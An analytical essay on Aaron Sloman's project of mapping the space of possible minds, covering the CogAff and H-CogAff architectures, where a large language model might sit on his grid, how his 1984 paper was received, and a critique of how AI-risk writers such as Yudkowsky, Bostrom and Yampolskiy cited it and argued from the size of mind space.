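The ant has a few hundred thousand neurons, while the rat has about 200 million, which need far more food and take longer to grow. On a salt flat with few landmarks and no obstacles, most of the rat's extra abilities would be wasted. In a barn where the farmer keeps moving the hay bales, they justify the extra food and growing time. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, therefore wanted assessments to describe a design's strengths and weaknesses in different conditions, as the better consumer reports do. A buyer with thin walls, for example, learns more from a washing machine's noise level than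 from its overall mark.

Biologists measure fitness with a single number, roughly how many surviving offspring animals of a given type leave on average. This number sums up how a design fared in one environment. It doesn't show which features helped, and it can change when the environment does. In the abstract of a 2000 paper, Sloman pointed out that when one species' design evolves, the niches of other species change. If owls evolve better hearing, mice that used to be quiet enough no longer are, even though the mice haven't changed. He added that there will in general never be a unique answer to whether a change increases fitness. That claim is too strong if fitness just means the number of offspring in a given environment, but it is right about comparisons across many niches.

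Robot designers face similar trade-offs. Hawes, Wyatt and Sloman noted that the choice of software can restrict how a robot's components communicate, and they described understanding these trade-offs as a major open issue for AI. For example, if all components share one store of information, adding a new component is easy, but the components may have to wait for one another.

Sloman suggested exploring the two spaces by looking for the major discontinuities in evolution and comparing the designs and requirements before and after each one. He thought simulating evolution on a computer would not be enough, because it might produce an impressive design that nobody understood.

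### The CogAff schema

The CogAff schema, which takes its name from Birmingham's Cognition and Affect project, is a grid for describing designs. Its rows are three kinds of processing, which Sloman thought had probably evolved in this order:

- Reactive mechanisms respond automatically when certain conditions arise. Many of them can work at once, and their effects can be inside the mind as well as outside it.
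- Deliberative mechanisms work out what would happen if the creature did one thing or another. They can form plans with several steps and choose among them.
- Meta-management mechanisms observe and evaluate what the rest of the mind is doing, and partly redirect it.

The columns are perception, central processing and action. Perception ranges from detecting a flash to seeing that a face is happy, and action ranges from contracting a muscle to greeting a friend, so both columns also have their own levels.

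Any of the nine boxes can be empty, and Sloman suggested that insects may have only the reactive row. If we record only whether each box is filled, there are 2^9, or 512, possible patterns. Designs with the same pattern can still differ in what the boxes contain and how they are connected.

Sloman argues for adding mechanisms that supervise others partly because they reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose a robot has ten modules, each suited to a different kind of situation. Without a supervisor, each module must check whether to stop and which of the other nine should take over, which makes 90 possible handovers. A supervisor that recognises the situation needs only ten rules, one for each module. But a simple reactive switch could apply those rules, so this argument supports layered control in general better than it supports CogAff's three layers.

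### A bin in the cycle lane

Suppose a woman is cycling to the station, rehearsing a job interview in her head, when the wind blows a bin over in front of her. The table shows one way of dividing her response among the nine boxes.

| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-management | Sees that the driver behind looks worried | Notices that her mind had wandered | Raises a hand to reassure the driver |
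| Deliberative | Recognises a bin with a gap beside it | Compares using the gap with stopping | Carries out the chosen plan |
| Reactive | Detects a shape that is growing fast | Matches it to a pattern for danger | Brakes |

An alarm mechanism, an extension of the reactive layer, acts first. It receives signals from all the main parts of the mind and can send commands to all of them, so it can stop the rehearsal as well as start the braking. It has to match patterns instead of reasoning to be fast enough, so it sometimes makes mistakes. The cyclist might brake just as hard for a shadow, although she would do so less often with practice.

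The deliberative layer takes longer. She could ride through the gap, but a car is coming up beside her, so she imagines what would happen if she did and decides to stop. Meanwhile, reactive mechanisms keep her balanced.

Through meta-management, she realises that she was paying more attention to the interview than to the road, and she decides to wait and rehearse on the train. This layer can also change how easily alarms interrupt her, for instance by adjusting the threshold of her attention filter. Its control is only partial, so she may well start thinking about the interview again at the next junction.

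In Sloman's architectures, all three layers work at the same time, and the higher ones do not always dominate. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman 2002) contrasts this approach with designs by James Albus and Nils Nilsson, in which information seems to travel up through the layers and back down.

### H-CogAff

The schema makes no claim about how any particular creature works, so studying people cannot refute it. H-CogAff (the H stands for "human") is a claim about how people work. It fills all nine of the schema's boxes with many mechanisms that run at once, and adds long-term memory and the motive generators and attention filter from Sloman's earlier work. It also has a store of "personae", or styles of control that a person's culture helps to form. Someone may think and behave differently at home, at the office and in the pub because a different persona controls the top layer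 in each place.

H-CogAff is also supposed to develop as a person grows up. Sloman criticised Pat Langley and John Laird for defining an architecture as fixed, which he thought ruled out studying this development. Rosenbloom's definition allows for development.

In 2004 Sloman invited criticism of both the schema and H-CogAff, and described H-CogAff as "clearly too simple to be taken seriously" as a model of human minds. *Modelling Behaviour Change using Cognitive Agent Simulations* (2021) adopted a simplified version of H-CogAff as a representative example of a layered architecture, not as the only right one. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) contains a diagram of a human-like mind that draws partly on Sloman's work and gives emotion its own box. Sloman saw emotions as by-products of other parts, and had warned that a box labelled "emotion" may beg the question.

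These uses show that the design is convenient, but they don't show that people have it. Evidence from brain damage is more relevant to that question. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on standard intelligence tests but badly when they had to organise a few simple errands in a shopping street. One might expect this if meta-management were damaged and deliberation largely intact. But many other theories also separate solving a problem from managing one's own activities, so this evidence does not favour H-CogAff in particular.

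### Breaking up "consciousness"

Sloman also used architectures to clarify ordinary words about the mind. Sloman's 2010 example was a sleepwalker who gets dressed, opens a door and goes downstairs. The sleepwalker seems conscious, because they must be able to see the stairs, but also unconscious, because they are asleep. The word "conscious" therefore probably covers several capacities that usually occur together, only some of which are present in a sleepwalker.

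Sloman called such words cluster concepts. On his view, "consciousness" refers to a large, ill-defined collection of capacities, and no subset of them is necessary or sufficient. He wanted to replace it with many architecture-based concepts, each defined by what one kind of architecture makes possible. As a comparison, he said that asking how well a computer tidies its stored files makes no sense if the computer has no system for managing files.

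The layers give several kinds of awareness. If a flea has only reactive mechanisms, it is aware of the chimpanzee it bites in the sense that the animal's warmth triggers suitable responses. If the chimpanzee can deliberate, it can also be aware of things that have not happened, such as another bite. A creature with meta-management can notice that an itch has distracted it. Sloman thought that if this layer also had access to the intermediate results of perception, the creature would have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.

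Critics of functionalism use the term "zombie" for a creature that has all these mechanisms but feels nothing. Sloman replied that once we have fully described the zombie's internal states and processes, the claim that something is still missing becomes incomprehensible. His opponents do find the claim comprehensible, so his reply mostly restates the disagreement.

He also proposed a test that both sides could use. People with broadly similar minds come to hold opposite views about consciousness, so a good theory should offer a single design for a learning system that could develop any of these views. He thought no existing design came close to meeting this standard.

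In *Commentary on "An alternative to working on machine consciousness", by Aaron Sloman*, the philosopher Catherine Legg (2009) argued that mapping the possible designs behind a disputed concept does not reduce to either of David Hume's two kinds of knowledge, relations of ideas (as in mathematics) and matters of fact. Such mapping also differs from surveying people's intuitions about the concept, as experimental philosophers do.

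Replacing a vague question with precise ones does not always make decisions easier. Sloman wanted to replace "Can a newborn baby feel pain?" with questions about which of many types of pain, such as P5 or P27, a newborn's architecture allows. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that such young babies felt pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had weaker stress responses and fewer complications. A doctor who learnt that newborns can have P5 but not P27 would still have to judge whether P5 was bad enough to need treatment.

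### The grid and the 1984 list

The grid puts some of the 1984 dimensions into a sensible order. Logical inference and dynamic plans belong mostly in the deliberative row, and meta-motives and self-awareness in the meta-management row. Placing the last two in the same row makes sense because meta-motives depend on self-awareness.

Modelling others, a separate entry in 1984, has a similar requirement, which Sloman called meta-semantic competence, the ability to represent things that themselves represent something. The children who knew where Maxi would look for his chocolate had this ability, and people also need it to remember a past belief that they now know is false. But a mind might be good at representing other people's thoughts and bad at representing its own, and the grid has no separate places for the two abilities.

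The grid leaves out whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it moves, whether anyone can reprogram it, and how much it can store. Like the 1984 list, it also omits learning. In 2004 Sloman said that specifying an architecture means stating the types of components, their functions, the connections between them, and the forms of representation they use. The grid gives only a rough indication of the components and their functions.

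Very different systems can therefore fill the same boxes. Brooks's robots have several levels of competence, but the levels he built would all go in the reactive row. Catriona Kennedy designed a software protection system in her doctoral work with several monitors that watch the main system and also watch and repair one another, so an intruder would have to disable all of them at once. On the grid, this system looks the same as one with a single monitor that nothing else checks.

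Researchers also use the row labels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts agent architectures into deliberative, reactive and hybrid. Its deliberative agents have symbolic representations of their surroundings and can reason, while its reactive agents have no internal representations of their surroundings. Sloman called a mechanism deliberative only if it compared alternative multi-step actions. A program that draws a single conclusion from stored facts and acts on it would be deliberative under the 2026 definition but not under Sloman's.

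### Placing a large neural network

A large language model is hard to place on the grid because its designers have not divided it into modules for reacting, planning and self-monitoring. Its layers are only sets of simple units, each passing its results to the next. It could still be placed on the grid, since Sloman held that the parts of a virtual machine need not match physical parts. A planner, for example, could be spread across many units that also do other jobs.

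Sloman's criterion for the deliberative row is that a system has to build descriptions whose meaning depends on their parts and how those parts are arranged, so that "move the bin, then the bike" differs from "move the bike, then the bin". In a "winner-takes-all" network, several patterns of activity compete, and the strongest determines what the system does. Sloman called this "proto-deliberative" because the network selects an option without representing a sequence of steps.

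Behaviour is weak evidence of deliberation, because a system may have stored suitable responses instead of working them out. Sloman noted that storing responses takes far more memory. Five options at each of eight steps, for example, give 390,625 possible sequences, although large networks can store a great deal.

Experiments on a network's internal activity are more informative. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, its internal activity already represented possible last words, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different word that still rhymed. The model was therefore doing more than reacting to the previous word. This still falls short of Sloman's criterion, because representing several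 possible endings is not the same as comparing several complete plans.

The model's place on the grid also depends on what counts as the system. In a single pass, the network turns the text so far into a prediction of the next word or part of a word and cannot go back. But a model that writes out its reasoning can propose a plan, find a fault in it and propose another, using the text as its workspace. The network and its text together meet Sloman's criterion much more clearly than the network does in a single pass.

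The evidence for meta-management is weaker. In another experiment in 2025, Lindsey added activity representing a concept to models' internal processing and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests that the model has some ability to observe its own states, but not that it has a separate process monitoring its work as it goes along, which Sloman's stricter kind of introspection requires.

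Alarms are easier to find outside the network. Developers sometimes run a separate program that monitors a model's output and stops dangerous answers. But a program that reads only the text gets much less information than Sloman's alarm, which has inputs from every main part of the mind.

The columns fit least well because a network has no clear point where perception ends or action begins, although its early layers deal mainly with the form of the input and its last layers with the choice of output. The rows show only whether a mechanism is present, but a network may plan ahead in one task and rely on stored responses in another.

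## How the 1984 proposal was received

Sloman spent decades refining his architectures, but the paper that proposed mapping them drew little attention at first. It appeared in *The Mind and the Machine* (Torrance, 1984), a collection on the philosophy of AI edited by Stephen Torrance, a philosopher at Middlesex Polytechnic in London. The collection grew out of an Anglo-French philosophy colloquium that Middlesex and the University of Lille III held in April 1983. Ellis Horwood published it in a series on artificial intelligence, so a paper written for philosophers was marketed to AI researchers.

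The volume was short, at 213 pages, but not especially obscure. It had British and American publishers, and 33 libraries in Japan's academic catalogue still hold it. There is no obvious record of anyone reviewing Sloman's chapter at the time. This is common for chapters in conference volumes, because a reviewer with a page or two for a whole collection can say little about any one chapter.

### What critics had already disputed

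Sloman's 1978 book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, had attracted far more attention than the 1984 proposal did. Kenneth Sayre (1979) reviewed it in *Philosophy of Science*, Douglas Hofstadter (1980) gave it twelve pages in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, and Stephen Stich (1981) gave it eight in the *Philosophical Review*. Hofstadter was not an opponent of AI, and his own *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came out in Britain in the same series as Sloman's book, with Boden as general editor.

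Hofstadter and Stich both criticised chapter 2, where Sloman argued that explaining how something is possible is a central part of science, even if no observation could refute the explanation. The 1984 proposal depends on this claim, since nobody has met or built most of the minds it covers.

But a theory that allowed every imaginable mind could never be wrong, and it would tell us nothing.

Sloman put Stich's review online in December 2014 with a reply, and he did not change his position. In his notes to the online edition, he maintains that the most powerful explanations in science show how new kinds of thing are possible. In an abstract for the 2019 version, he still contrasted this view with the common one that science is mainly about laws.

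The history of chemistry gives him some support, because a theory of which elements are possible once guided the search for a missing one. In the early 1920s, element 72 had not been found. Some chemists expected it to be a rare earth, but Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that it would resemble zirconium. Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy therefore looked in zirconium ores, and in 1923 they announced that they had found the element, which they named hafnium.

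But the same case also supports the critics. Bohr's theory was impressive because it ruled out element 72 being a rare earth, and it would have been in trouble if the element had turned out to be one. Claims about what is possible seem to belong in science when they come from a theory that also says what is impossible. The 1984 list of dimensions rules out very little. One can add that no mind has meta-motives without representing its own motives, but this is true by definition, so no experiment could test it. A theory of minds comparable to Bohr's would have to rule out combinations of features that sound coherent. Sloman hoped for such a theory, but in 1984 he had none and was proposing the search for one.

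### Ignored or influential?

When the science writer Philip Ball was working on *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman told him that his thinking on these matters had "largely been ignored". Ball disagreed, reporting that AI researchers credit the 1984 paper with a catalytic effect.

Sloman's evidence is his own experience, and he was well placed to know how seldom colleagues had taken up his questions. He described his 2010 article on machine consciousness as extending "three decades of work" arguing that researchers should study many kinds of minds, not just those of human adults. But he had asked several disciplines to carry out a survey, so seeing people quote the request would not have made him feel heard.

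Ball's evidence is what researchers say, some of it in print. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan credited Sloman with a "great phrase" in a talk that took the phrase as its title (Shanahan, 2018, *The Space of Possible Minds*), and Yampolskiy opened his 2014 survey with Sloman's paper. Both acknowledgements came about thirty years or more after the paper. They show that it gave people a name and a picture they found useful. A catalytic effect would mean that researchers did different work because they had read the paper, which is much harder to establish from later acknowledgements.

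The people who knew Sloman's work best did not treat the 1984 paper as central to it. Dean Petters's introduction to the volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues lists twelve works that Sloman wrote or co-wrote, but not the 1984 paper. In the same volume, Boden credits the 1978 book with the attempt to outline the space of all possible minds. The omission is only weak evidence that the paper had little influence, because admirers may not have needed it when they had the book and dozens of later papers to choose from.

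Citation counts would not settle the question. Databases cover 1980s book chapters poorly, and a citation from an author who borrows the title counts as much as one from an author who tries to carry out the survey.

Sloman and Ball can both be right, because the phrase spread while very few people compared designs in the detail that Sloman had asked for. He may have contributed to this by not publishing a sequel to the 1978 book. He wrote part of one around 1985, but left it unpublished because he was dissatisfied with many of the ideas and thought that nobody had defined "computation" well enough. A reader of the 1984 paper who wanted a full-length treatment would have had to piece one together from articles.

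### Boden's explanation

Boden wrote that Sloman's work as a whole, not just the 1984 proposal, was recognized late because it did not fit the intellectual fashions of the time. British AI researchers, who could argue with him in person, always respected him, and so did the American pioneers. Later generations in the United States knew him much less well. He published relatively little, partly because he spent a lot of time helping other people with their research, and most of what he published was on philosophical topics.

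The clearest example is his work on vision. In the 1970s his group wrote POPEYE, a program that tried to read words in messy pictures made of dots, with some parts missing and others that did not belong. In one picture the dots suggest the word "EXIT". Detecting a line of dots helps the program find an E, but once it has tentatively identified the word as "EXIT", it can use that guess to look for the line. POPEYE ran both processes together and could stop examining the dots once it had enough evidence to choose a word.

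Then David Marr, at MIT, persuaded most of the field to approach vision differently. Marr asked how a brain or computer gets from a flat image to a description of the surfaces around it, mostly without knowing what the objects are. His theory had the advantage of addressing how people see the shape of unfamiliar objects, and Boden concedes that Sloman had said little about this. By the time Marr's book *Vision* appeared in 1982, POPEYE was far from the mainstream and Sloman had lost his funding. According to Sloman, there was also a practical reason, because researchers were giving up specialised AI languages for general ones such as Pascal and C, which made programs like his harder to write.

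Sloman's work on architecture faced other obstacles. Few people in AI were trying to model a whole mind, and most of those who tried left out emotion. Younger American researchers also tended to dismiss any theory without a running program. For years Sloman had no such program, and MINDER1, the simulated nursery of the 1990s, covered only a small part of what he had proposed.

The lack of a program can't be the whole explanation, though. Braitenberg's *Vehicles* described imaginary machines, and Minsky's *The Society of Mind* set out a theory of the whole mind without a program to implement it, yet both books found many readers in the same decade. *Vehicles* was short, *The Society of Mind* was divided into very short chapters, and people could enjoy either without knowing the literature. The 1984 proposal was a chapter in a conference volume, which was unlikely to reach such a wide audience.

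Philosophers resisted the proposal partly because many of them believed that scientific findings were irrelevant to philosophy. They must also have disliked the claim in Sloman's book that those who ignored computing would soon be "professionally incompetent". McCarthy (1987), in a draft review of John Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence*, complained that almost all philosophers who wrote about AI avoided its technical side, even in their professional literature. When Boden was compiling *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* for Oxford University Press in the late 1980s, one of the publisher's advisers wanted her to drop Sloman's "Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions" as "unrepresentative" and "irrelevant". She agreed that it was unrepresentative, because she thought it was years ahead of its time, and she kept it in.

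Boden writes that fashions changed in the 1990s, when psychologists and the newspapers became interested in emotion and AI researchers followed. The neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale and the psychologist David Milner argued that the brain has separate visual pathways for recognising things and for acting on them. One of their patients could recognise an envelope but couldn't post it through a slot, while another could post it but couldn't say what it was. In 1998 Goodale and a colleague cited a paper on vision that Sloman had published in 1989. Boden thinks even they missed Sloman's point, since he had argued for many visual pathways, not just two.

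The American defence research agency DARPA invited Sloman to a workshop on cognitive systems in 2002, and the European Union funded two large robotics projects at Birmingham. British computer scientists chose "The Architecture of Brain and Mind", which Sloman moderated, as one of their Grand Challenges for future research. It aimed to combine brain-like processes and high-level thinking in one working robot. A less welcome inquiry also came in 2002, when a government-funded centre in California telephoned to ask about modelling the emotions of terrorists. Sloman said that this was beyond the state of the art, and the caller replied that nobody else had told him so.

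Some philosophers also changed their minds, but more slowly. A reviewer of *The Digital Phoenix*, a collection of 26 essays on how computing was changing philosophy, pointed out that Sloman had written about the same theme more than twenty years earlier. Boden listed many philosophers who now took AI seriously, as defenders or critics, but she thought that most still knew too little about the details to engage productively with Sloman's work.

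She is well informed but not neutral. She had known Sloman since 1962, helped him found the Sussex programme, and calls him "a very dear friend". When a British science magazine asked several people in 2003 which advance in their field the public would be celebrating fifty years later, she chose his approach to mental architecture. Her account is most reliable on events she saw herself, such as the exchange with the publisher's adviser. It is less reliable on what the field lost by ignoring him, because she barely considers whether researchers had good reasons to pursue other approaches.

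One such reason is that learning from data worked very well. Sloman remarked in his notes to the online edition that vision research had mostly not followed the directions he recommended, and that a vast amount of work had gone into statistical learning. He thought the successes of these methods were "all narrowly bounded by the data used". Later progress has made that judgement look much too pessimistic. Researchers who could train a network to do a task had less need for a theory of the parts a mind requires, so interest in his questions would probably have declined even if his approach had been more fashionable.

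Boden's explanation also fits the 1984 paper only in part. Marr's success explains what happened to POPEYE, but the paper had little to do with vision. The general neglect of whole minds and the distrust between philosophy and AI are more relevant, because the paper belonged to both fields and Sloman used it to ask each to take an interest in the other. The recognition after 1990 was mainly for his work on emotion and architecture, and none of the honours Boden mentions was for mapping the space of possible minds.

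### Ball's talk to the AISB

By 2026 the idea was the subject of its own talk at the AISB, the British society for research on AI and the simulation of behaviour. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball proposed a single framework for thinking about what minds are and what they can do, and he was willing to look for them in plants and bacteria as well as machines. He argued that people should stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others, and he connected this with practical questions such as what rights animals should have, how worried we should be about sentient AI, and how we might talk to aliens.

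The title of the talk is Sloman's phrase, but Ball's synopsis does not mention him. After forty years, the phrase may have passed into general use, which would be a partial success but would not lead readers to Sloman's other work.

The arguments have also changed. Ball's aim of mapping minds "without prioritizing the human" is very close to Sloman's, and goes further than the 1984 list, which favours things that people do well. But Ball also warned that too narrow a view of minds could lead us to devalue human thought as a "machine-like, algorithmic process". Sloman, by contrast, thought that a human mind was a virtual machine, and that people who found this insulting underestimated what machines could be.

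## How AI risk writers cited the 1984 paper

Writers on the risks of advanced AI often describe human minds as a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds. The phrase resembles the title of Sloman's 1984 paper, but among their best-known texts on the subject, the earliest that definitely cites the paper dates from 2014.

### The reference lists

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that human beings are poor examples of "minds-in-general", because evolution fitted them to life as hunter-gatherers. He took his explanation of why human minds are so alike from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, and each is present in only a fifth of the population. Only one person in 3,125 will then have a complete eye. A complicated organ can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of the species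 has the genes for it, and the same applies to the machinery of thought. Sloman does not appear in the reference list of the 2002 paper or of the version published in 2007.

Yudkowsky finished a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in August 2006, and it appeared as a book chapter in 2008. Yampolskiy quotes its description of a map on which a tiny circle contains all humans, a larger one contains all biological life, and the rest is for other minds. Yudkowsky's short essay "The Design Space of Minds-in-General", also from 2008, has a similar map, which he called one of his standard diagrams and credited to nobody else. The essay is now hosted on the online forum LessWrong, where a page titled *Mind Space* defines the term in one sentence and doesn't mention Sloman either.

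The philosopher Nick Bostrom also began *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by asking readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster". He placed the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill close together there because their brains have nearly the same architecture. Bostrom gave no source for this picture, and Sloman is not in his references. He did quote Yudkowsky on the magazine artists who drew giant insects carrying off women, as if an insect would find a woman attractive, and he credited the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on the goals that many different machines would share.

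Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model" in 2012. In a 2013 companion paper on safety engineering, they traced the architecture and goals of the human brain to the environments in which the species developed, citing Tooby and Cosmides.

Yampolskiy then opened *The Universe of Minds* by citing Sloman's paper. He published a version of *The Universe of Minds* in 2015 as *The space of possible mind designs*, a title even closer to Sloman's. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) cited Sloman again in *Artificial Fun*, and a later article, *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*, has the same list of citations with one addition.

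| Work | Cites Sloman (1984)? | How it describes the space | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, *Levels of Organization* (2002, published 2007) | No | "Minds-in-general" | Tooby and Cosmides, on human evolution |
| Yudkowsky, "Positive and Negative Factor" (2008) | Not confirmed | Humans as a tiny circle on a map | Nobody, in the passage about the map |
| Yudkowsky, "The Design Space of Minds-in-General" (2008) | No | Humans as a dot in "mind design space" | Nobody |
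| Yampolskiy and Fox, "Human Mental Model" (2012) | Not confirmed | Humanity is not at the centre | Not confirmed |
| Bostrom (2012) | No | Humans as a tight cluster | Nobody for the space; Yudkowsky and Omohundro on other points |
| Yampolskiy (2014) | Yes, in the first sentence | An infinite set of programs | Sloman, Yudkowsky, Havel, Goertzel, Hall and others |
| Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) | Yes | "Vast" | Sloman, Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy |
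| *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* | Yes | A "universe of possible minds" | The same four and Hall |

Doyle had made all possible minds his subject in 1982, two years before Sloman's paper appeared, so similar wording in Yudkowsky or Bostrom is not evidence that they got the idea from Sloman.

A citation is only weak evidence of influence. Yampolskiy's text gives Sloman's title correctly, but his reference list gives it as "The Structure and Space of Possible Minds". *Artificial Fun* has the same mistake in its reference list and probably copied the entry from Yampolskiy's paper. The repeated error suggests how the citation spread, but not whether anyone read Sloman's paper.

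### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy defines a mind as an intelligence that exists in a real or simulated body and has knowledge about its environment. He reasons that if materialism is true, a computer could accurately simulate a human mind, and the simulation would be a program. He therefore treats minds as the programs that show intelligence when run. Since one can write any program as a binary number, every mind has its own number.

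To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he starts with a mind M whose favourite number is N. He copies M and changes the favourite number to N + 1. He counts this single difference as enough to make the copy a different mind, and he can repeat the step forever. The minds are also countable, meaning that one could list them all, because each corresponds to a whole number.

The proof works only if nothing limits a mind's memory. Minds with 1,000 bits of memory can have at most 2^1000 different favourite numbers between them, and Yampolskiy accepts that physics may limit the size of any mind that actually runs.

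The proof also shows little about designs. Under Rosenbloom's definition of architecture, a new favourite number is a variation within the same architecture, like learning French. All the minds in the series therefore have M's architecture and would share one point on a map of architectures.

Yampolskiy offers two other proofs that do change the design. In one, the first mind pauses for one nanosecond after every step of computation, the next pauses for two, and so on. In the other, each new mind has more sensors or limbs. These differences are quantitative in the terms of Sloman's 1984 list. Sloman wanted to know what kinds of mind there are, and these proofs produce endless versions of one kind.

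### A procedure for listing every mind

Yampolskiy then describes a procedure that would generate all minds. It checks whether a whole number encodes a mind, keeps the number if it does, discards it otherwise, and goes on to the next. He suggests 42 as a possible starting point, though a complete list would have to start from the smallest number.

Rice's theorem on comparing programs also rules out a general test for whether a program is a mind, if being a mind depends on what the program does. Yampolskiy acknowledges this and proposes a time limit for each check.

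A fixed time limit conflicts with his proof from delays. Suppose an examiner allows each program an hour, and M needs a million steps to show any intelligence. A delay of 3.6 milliseconds after each step would use up the whole hour, so the examiner would reject that version of M and every slower one. Fewer than 3.6 million of the infinitely many delayed minds would get on the list. The usual remedy is to retest the rejected programs repeatedly, with a longer limit each time. Every program that eventually shows intelligence would then get on the list, but the examiner could never permanently rule out any of the others.

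The procedure also requires a yes-or-no answer to whether each program is a mind. That assumes a single boundary between minds and other things, which Sloman had advised researchers to stop looking for, as Yampolskiy reports in his first paragraph. Even a thermostat's control program has a number, so the examiner must accept or reject it. Yampolskiy's own search for the smallest mind illustrates the problem. He suggests that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, might count as a mind, and gives an example with only 22 instructions. But such a machine has no knowledge of its environment until somebody gives it a program, so it doesn't seem to meet his definition.

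He also argues that people can never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some minds have far more. This follows if understanding a system requires a separate mental state for each of its states. But understanding in the ordinary sense requires much less. For example, a programmer can understand a counter with any number of digits by reading a few lines of code.

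### From structure to size

Yampolskiy's survey of taxonomies is closer to what Sloman had asked for. Besides Sloman's list and Havel's space of abilities, it includes Goertzel's classification, which is mostly about embodiment. One of Goertzel's categories is the "mindplex", a set of cooperating units that are each a mind. According to *Ben Goertzel's "Kinds of Minds"*, a forum post about the same chapter, Goertzel also separates minds with enormous computing resources from those with modest ones. The post includes a request for other literature comparing kinds of minds and recommends Yampolskiy's article, so a reader who followed that recommendation would have found Sloman.

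Hall classifies the stages that a developing AI might reach by comparing them with people. Four of his six terms form roughly a single scale. A hypohuman system is less capable than a person, a diahuman one reaches the human level in some areas but lacks general intelligence, an epihuman one is slightly beyond people, and a hyperhuman one is far beyond them. The other two terms do not fit on this scale. A parahuman mind is similar to a human one but not identical, such as that of a person with technological enhancements, and an allohuman mind is as capable as a human one but in different areas.

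Yampolskiy presents these schemes side by side without combining them or asking which differences matter most. His own contribution is mainly about how many kinds of mind are possible. He calls the differences between human minds trivial compared with "the full infinite spectrum of possible mind designs".

Yudkowsky's map has a similar emphasis. It shows that humans are a subset of living things, and that living things with minds are a subset of all minds. But it has no axes or scale, so drawing the human circle ten times larger would not change the relations it shows.

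Sloman had asked how the space of possible minds is structured, while these writers stressed how big it is and how little of it human beings occupy. This emphasis suited their purpose, which was to stop readers from imagining an AI as a person or assuming that all AIs would be alike. Yudkowsky compared the word "AI" to a word for "everything that isn't a duck". Readers can see that such a word is a poor basis for predictions without knowing how the things it covers differ from one another. But predicting what a particular AI will do requires the kind of detail that Sloman had asked for.

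Yampolskiy proposed a new field, "intellectology", to study possible minds and, among other tasks, find out how they are distributed across the space of minds. He already expected the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds", but nobody can say what most possible minds are like without knowing that distribution.

### From "many" to "most"

We can find out what most members of a finite group are like by counting them, but this doesn't work for an infinite set. Suppose there are only two designs, a human-like mind H and an alien mind A, and each can have any whole number as its favourite. By Yampolskiy's argument, there are infinitely many minds of each design. If we list them as H1, A1, H2, A2 and so on, half the minds in any long stretch from the start are human-like. If we list exactly the same minds as H1, A1, A2, H2, A3, A4 and so on, only a third are.

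We also can't give infinitely many minds the same probability, because any probability above zero would make the total more than one, and a probability of zero would make the total zero. To say what most minds are like, we need a probability measure, a rule that gives each set of minds a share of a total of one, and the measure has to favour some minds over others.

Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so their share of an endless list shrinks towards zero however the list is ordered. The same is true of all the octopuses that have ever lived and all the AI systems that anybody will ever build, so this does not show whether those systems will resemble people.

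A limit on length would make the set finite. Yudkowsky considered the minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or less. He wrote that any claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and that a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He advised against saying that all minds do something or that none do. This is sensible, but the huge number is misleading, because some claims are true of every program. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program of any length can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

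If program length is limited, one could choose a program by tossing a coin for each bit. This gives a measure, but it depends on the programming language, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does. Depending on the language, coin tosses might produce alien minds far more or far less often than human-like ones.

Even a measure that everyone accepted would have little to do with risk, because people don't choose AI designs at random. Most long strings of letters are gibberish, but the next book a library buys probably won't be. The minds that people build depend on developers' goals, methods and data, so estimating how many will be unlike ours would require evidence about engineering and economics. Yudkowsky partly recognised this in his 2008 chapter, where he wrote that the task was to choose a particular AI design whose good effects people could justifiably expect, rather than to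 predict what an arbitrary design would do.

### A majority of superior minds

Ziesche and Yampolskiy drew a stronger conclusion from the size of the space. They asked whether people who lived for thousands of years, or whose minds had been enhanced, would run out of things to enjoy. They defined a function, fun(x, y), which is true when a mind x can turn information y into knowledge and either has never done so before or enjoys the process. They could not prove that any human mind has an infinite supply of fun, but they thought the supply was enormous and growing.

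Before reaching this question, they wrote that the space of possible minds had been shown to be vast, citing Sloman, Goertzel, Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. They treated the space as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms. They concluded that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds", since human minds can perform only a limited number of these algorithms.

Sloman is an odd source to cite for the size of the space of possible minds, because he argued that the space has many discontinuities and extremes, and quite a small space could have both.

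The conclusion does not follow from the premises either. They imply that there are infinitely many algorithms no human being could carry out, but such an algorithm need not be intelligent. A chess program that made a beginner's mistakes and waited a thousand years after each step would take longer than a human lifetime to carry out. There are also infinitely many programs less intelligent than people, such as copies of one unintelligent program that differ only in a stored number. With infinitely many programs on each side, "majority" has no meaning without a measure. The conclusion also assumes a single scale of intelligence.

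Ziesche and Yampolskiy's treatment of fun requires only that minds and pieces of information can be listed, so they could have removed the claim about intelligence without affecting the rest of their paper. *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* nevertheless repeats the claim.

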